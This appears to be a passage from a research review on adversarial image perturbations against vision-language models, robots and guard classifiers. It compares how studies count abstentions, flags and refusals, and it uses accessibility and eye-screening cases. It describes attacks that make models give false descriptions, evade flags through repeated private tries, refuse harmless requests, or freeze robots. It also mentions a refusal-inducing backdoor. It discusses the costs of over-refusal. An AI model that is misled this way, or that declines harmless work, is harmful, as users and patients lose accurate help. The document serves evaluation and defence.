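If Claude, Grok or Gemini declined many of the SSA-CWA images, that caution almost entirely disappeared under the stronger attack. It is less clear whether the same is true of the GPT-6 models. Replies that missed the target could be any mix of correct, vague or wrong descriptions and abstentions. The figures are also approximate. On 1,000 images under M-Attack-V2, abstentions could have made up at most 39% to 48% of replies from the GPT-6 models and 12% of those from Gemini.

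A ceiling on abstentions doesn't limit flags, because a reply can mention something odd and still describe the attacker's target, as some of o3's did. M-Attack-V2 succeeded against o3 on 98% of images. Zhao and colleagues sort o3's replies into no reasoning, simple reasoning and zooming in, but they don't report how many were of each type or how often any model flagged an image. More reasoning made little difference to GPT-5. The attack fooled it 100% of the time at low effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high.

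M-Attack-V2 is a strong attack but not an adaptive one, because it was not designed to avoid flags. An attacker who also tried to suppress them might trigger fewer.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used a basic, decade-old technique to show how little an attacker needs. The study tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2. In one example, a model assured the user that a drug known to cause birth defects was generally safe to take during pregnancy. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or accept sexual images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%.

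Those rates don't show what happened when an attack failed. Where the rate is 22%, the other 78% of replies could include correct descriptions, flags and policy refusals. Refusals seem especially likely in tests with pictures of people and sexual content. The study of Qwen3-VL by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar doesn't give a flag rate either.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues illustrate one failure unrelated to noise. The picture showed a headline about a billionaire's death, and the attack was meant to make Grok see a particular billionaire instead. Grok rejected the claim that he had died because it found no other report of it. When asked a more general question, it only identified him, so a reader who saw the headline could wrongly conclude that he had died. Checking other sources can therefore protect a user even when the model hasn't noticed anything wrong with the image, but only if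 the reply makes a claim that can be checked.

Flags matter more under their definition of a successful attack than under Zhao and colleagues'. The model has to do what the attacker wants, and the exchange has to look ordinary to the person reading it. A remark about strange artefacts could therefore make an attack fail even if the description matched the target.

They also point out that an attacker can try out images in private and publish only one that works. A flag rate measured with one attempt per picture can therefore make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model flags 90% of the perturbed images that would otherwise mislead a user, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of ten versions escapes a flag is

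$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

and with twenty versions it is 88%. Real attempts probably aren't independent, because a model may flag every version of some pictures and no version of others. An evaluator could measure this directly by giving the attacker several attempts at each picture and counting the flag as a defence only if every misleading version gets one.

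## Who pays when a model declines to describe an image

The attackers described so far mostly wanted a false description, so an abstention was a setback for them. Other attackers want the model to decline, and they succeed whenever it does.

### Attacks that aim for a refusal

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Refusing Safe Prompts for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, perturbed ordinary photographs so that models would refuse harmless questions about them. They imagine a company posting such images online to make a competitor's assistant look unhelpful. They tested four open models, all now several generations old, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On average, the models refused 93% of the time when the attacker knew the user's exact question, and 88% when the attacker could only guess at the kind of question people ask. The perturbations hardly affected models that the attacker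 hadn't targeted.

Most of the damage remained when the questions weren't about the image. With the image still in the conversation, the models refused 86% of general knowledge questions, again when the attacker could only guess what people would ask. The attack sought replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", which are abstentions that don't tell the user that the image was altered or that another copy of it might work.

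Shao and colleagues also adapted two older attacks to the same aim. These are the results for one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, on one set of questions, with the last column worked out by subtraction:

| Perturbation | Refused | Right | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| Adapted from a jailbreak | 2% | 48% | 50% |
| Adapted from an attack that plants instructions | 51% | 3% | 46% |
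| Shao and colleagues' own | 88% | 3% | 9% |

If refusals count as successful attacks, the last attack is the strongest and the adapted jailbreak barely works, even though it cut the number of right answers almost in half. If wrong answers count instead, the ranking of the three attacks reverses, and the last one produces hardly more wrong answers than no attack. By robust accuracy, the last two attacks are equally damaging.

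Even here, the scoring might miss a reply that declines because of noise, such as "The image is too noisy for me to tell what it shows." GPT-4 classified replies as refusals or not, with instructions to look for words like "sorry" or "unfortunately", and that reply contains neither.

Developers can counter the attack by adding random noise to every image, but users with clean images then get more wrong answers. The noise cut LLaVA's refusals from over 90% to almost none, and it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to about 80%. Even if the noise restored accuracy on attacked images to the same 80%, users would get more right answers overall only if more than about 13% of images were attacked.

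An attacker can also target the separate guard model that many services use to screen each request. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made four such models classify harmless photographs as unsafe. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 75.6% to 85.9% of realistic user requests that the attacker hadn't seen, depending on the guard model. It succeeded less than 4% of the time on guard models it wasn't designed for. Compressing the image, as many websites do, reduced the success rate only slightly, from 78.4% to 71.2% on one guard model at 8/255.

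These are policy refusals, and they can harm the user more than a report of noise would. In a further test, Shi and colleagues chose which rule the photograph would appear to break, and one guard model labelled harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time. A user who is told that his picture breaks a rule has no reason to try a cleaner copy. If the service penalises repeated violations, he could also lose his account over harmless pictures.

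Attackers can also cause refusals by means other than perturbing images. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that exploit false alarms in text filters to block legitimate requests. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports near-perfect success at inducing refusals with a backdoor in the model.

### The same refusal as protection

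*Leave My Images Alone* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), by the same four researchers as the 2024 paper, presents this kind of perturbation as a way to protect privacy. The owner of a photograph adds the perturbation so that a model will refuse to tell a stranger who is in it or where it was taken. On six open models, including two newer ones, the average refusal rate was between 86% and 95%, depending on how well the owner could predict the questions. For LLaVA-1.5 on the question set in the table above, the published refusal rates are identical to those in the 2024 paper.

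In the first paper, a refusal harms an ordinary user, but in the second it protects the person in the photograph, who is harmed by a correct answer. A wrong answer may protect her too, since a stranger who is given the wrong city has not found her. Robust accuracy would then measure how often the protection failed.

The perturbation doesn't depend on why someone is asking, so a blind friend who asks an assistant to describe a protected holiday photograph would probably get the same refusal as a stranger. Repeating a question also weakens the protection. When the owner had prepared only for general questions, the refusal rate fell from 88% to about 70% over several rounds of conversation.

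A single refusal cost for every use is therefore hard to defend. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test of how models handle harmless requests about images, describes a model that refuses such requests as just as misaligned as one that leaks harmful information. That amounts to setting the refusal cost at 1, which may be right for some requests but would treat refusing to describe a holiday photograph as no better than leaking instructions for making a weapon.

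### Machines that stop

Some robots and experimental vehicles take their instructions from similar models, and they may do nothing when the model abstains. Studies differ on whether that counts as a successful attack.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs with misleading text that people can read, rather than faint perturbations. In one experiment, a small robotic vehicle had another vehicle in its path, and the right command was to stop. GPT-4o told the robotic vehicle to go ahead about 4% of the time without a sign and 88% of the time with a sign on the other vehicle. An attack succeeded only if the model gave the command the attacker wanted, so an attack meant to make the vehicle proceed failed if the model told it to stop.

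In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the opposite rule for their VLA-Fool tests of a simulated robot arm. They report the failure rate, which is one minus the share of tasks completed, and say it can also be read as the attack success rate. An arm that never moves hasn't completed its task, so it counts as a successful attack, just like an arm that picks up the wrong object.

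In a third study, *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) perturbed a robot's camera images to make it ignore its instructions and stay still. A perturbation of only 4/255 worked 76.2% of the time on average across three robot models, and 95.4% of the time on the most vulnerable one.

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf, and an attacker wants the cup in the bin. In 100 runs, the arm puts it on the shelf 20 times, puts it in the bin 30 times, drops it 10 times and doesn't move 40 times. The three rules give these results:

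| An attack succeeds when the arm ... | Runs that count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| does what the attacker chose (CHAI) | In the bin | 30% |
| doesn't move (FreezeVLA) | No movement | 40% |
| fails to complete the task (VLA-Fool) | In the bin, dropped or no movement | 80% |

A developer who made the arm stop whenever it was unsure could lower the first figure, but would raise the second and might raise the third.

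The first two studies' measures are both imperfect. Burbano and colleagues say that an attacker may want to slow a mission down or make the machine abandon it, but their measure captures this only if the attacker chose a command to stop. Some of their driving tests apparently used such a command, because one of their comparisons leaves out the stop and turn commands. Yan and colleagues give no failure rate for unattacked runs in their main results, and they mention that the robot already completed some kinds of task less often than others, so some of the failures they report would probably have happened without an attack.

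Laidlaw and Feizi's example of a good abstention was a self-driving car that comes to a controlled stop. Wang and colleagues point out that a sudden stop can cause a collision, and that a robot that freezes during surgery may harm the patient. They add that people can mistake a frozen robot for one that is on standby or has finished its task, which delays help. A controlled stop with an alarm would avoid that delay. The harm from stopping therefore depends on where the machine is and whether anyone knows it needs help. An idle warehouse arm may delay work by a few minutes.

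### Photographs by blind people

Blind people use image description to read labels, identify objects and learn what others have posted. They can't easily check whether a photograph they take is sharp or has the object in frame, so poor images are an everyday problem for them.

Gurari, Zhao and colleagues introduced VizWiz-Captions in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020). It contains about 39,000 such photographs, with five captions each. The paid workers who wrote the captions had a standard sentence for images too poor to describe, "Quality issues are too severe to recognize visual content," so an abstention can be the correct caption.

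The collection also shows how many of the five workers asked to caption each photograph found it unreadable. An evaluator could scale the penalty for declining a photograph by the share of workers who described it. Five workers give only a rough estimate of readability, but the estimate is based on real photographs rather than a perturbation budget.

The workers' judgement still isn't the same as the user's. Someone who has photographed one of two bottles in her kitchen may need to know only that the label is blue. A description too vague for a stranger could tell her which bottle it is, while the standard refusal would not. If she is checking the dose on a medicine bottle, a guess could be dangerous and another photograph takes seconds. Declining then does her almost no harm, provided the reply tells her how to improve the photograph, such as by moving the camera back or turning on a light.

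That advice is useless if she didn't take the picture. She can't retake an image that an attacker has perturbed on a website, so she would have to depend on a sighted person for help. With her own photo, the same abstention might delay her by only a few seconds.

Wrong descriptions also harm blind users. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) found that blind participants trusted automatic captions a lot. When a caption didn't fit the text around the picture, they often invented details to reconcile the two. They were more likely to suspect that a caption was wrong when it stressed the chance of error, so a warning on a wrong description may reduce the harm. The study is much older than today's assistants, whose fluent replies could make people trust them either more or less.

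### Eye screening in Thailand

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes the use of a Google system in eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' retinas, and the system checked the photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes. It was an image classifier rather than a vision-language model, but it could also decline to grade a picture, and the study examined how this affected the clinics.

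In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because they didn't meet its quality standard. The strict standard reduced the risk of a wrong grade, but many clinics couldn't provide the dark room that a good retinal photograph needs. Patients with ungradable images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean travelling and missing work. Some nurses were frustrated because they thought the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes.

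For one patient, an unnecessary trip does far less harm than a missed disease that can cause blindness, so the refusal cost should be low. If it were 0.05, the 21 refusals in every 100 images would do about as much harm as one wrong grade. But this assumes the patient can make the trip. If a patient with the disease stays at home because the hospital is too far away, the refusal has the same result as telling her her eyes are healthy. The refusal cost therefore depends partly on the roads and on how much a day off work costs, and a developer can't learn either from test images.

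The people who set the quality standard also don't bear most of its burden. A stricter standard can improve the accuracy a developer reports for graded images, but patients pay for the extra trips and specialists have to see more people.

### Keeping unreadable results in the count

Medical researchers have a method, called intention to diagnose, for handling tests that give no usable result. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012) recommended it for heart scans in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach to assess clinical performance of diagnostic tests*. The method keeps everyone who was supposed to get a diagnosis in the analysis. An unreadable scan counts as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if the patient doesn't.

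Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have an eye disease:

| Result | Has the disease | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72 | 54 |
| Negative | 8 | 666 |
| Unreadable | 20 | 180 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Both depend on what happens to the last row:

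| Unreadable images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 72 of 80 (90%) | 666 of 720 (92.5%) |
| Intention to diagnose | 72 of 100 (72%) | 666 of 900 (74%) |
| Counted as referrals to a specialist | 92 of 100 (92%) | 666 of 900 (74%) |

The first row shows how well the system grades the images it accepts. The second gives no credit for abstaining, as in the strict view of robustness. The third fits the Thai clinics better, because an ungradable image did lead to a referral there. Scored this way, the system looks very good at finding disease, but it also refers 180 healthy people only because their photographs were poor. If everyone with a positive result goes to the specialist but only half of the patients with unreadable images do, the system and the specialist together find 82 of the 100 cases.

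Leaving out unreadable images would also hide an attack designed to cause refusals. Suppose an attacker makes a random half of the readable images unreadable. Sensitivity and specificity among the graded images stay at 90% and 92.5%, but they fall to 36% and 37% by intention to diagnose.
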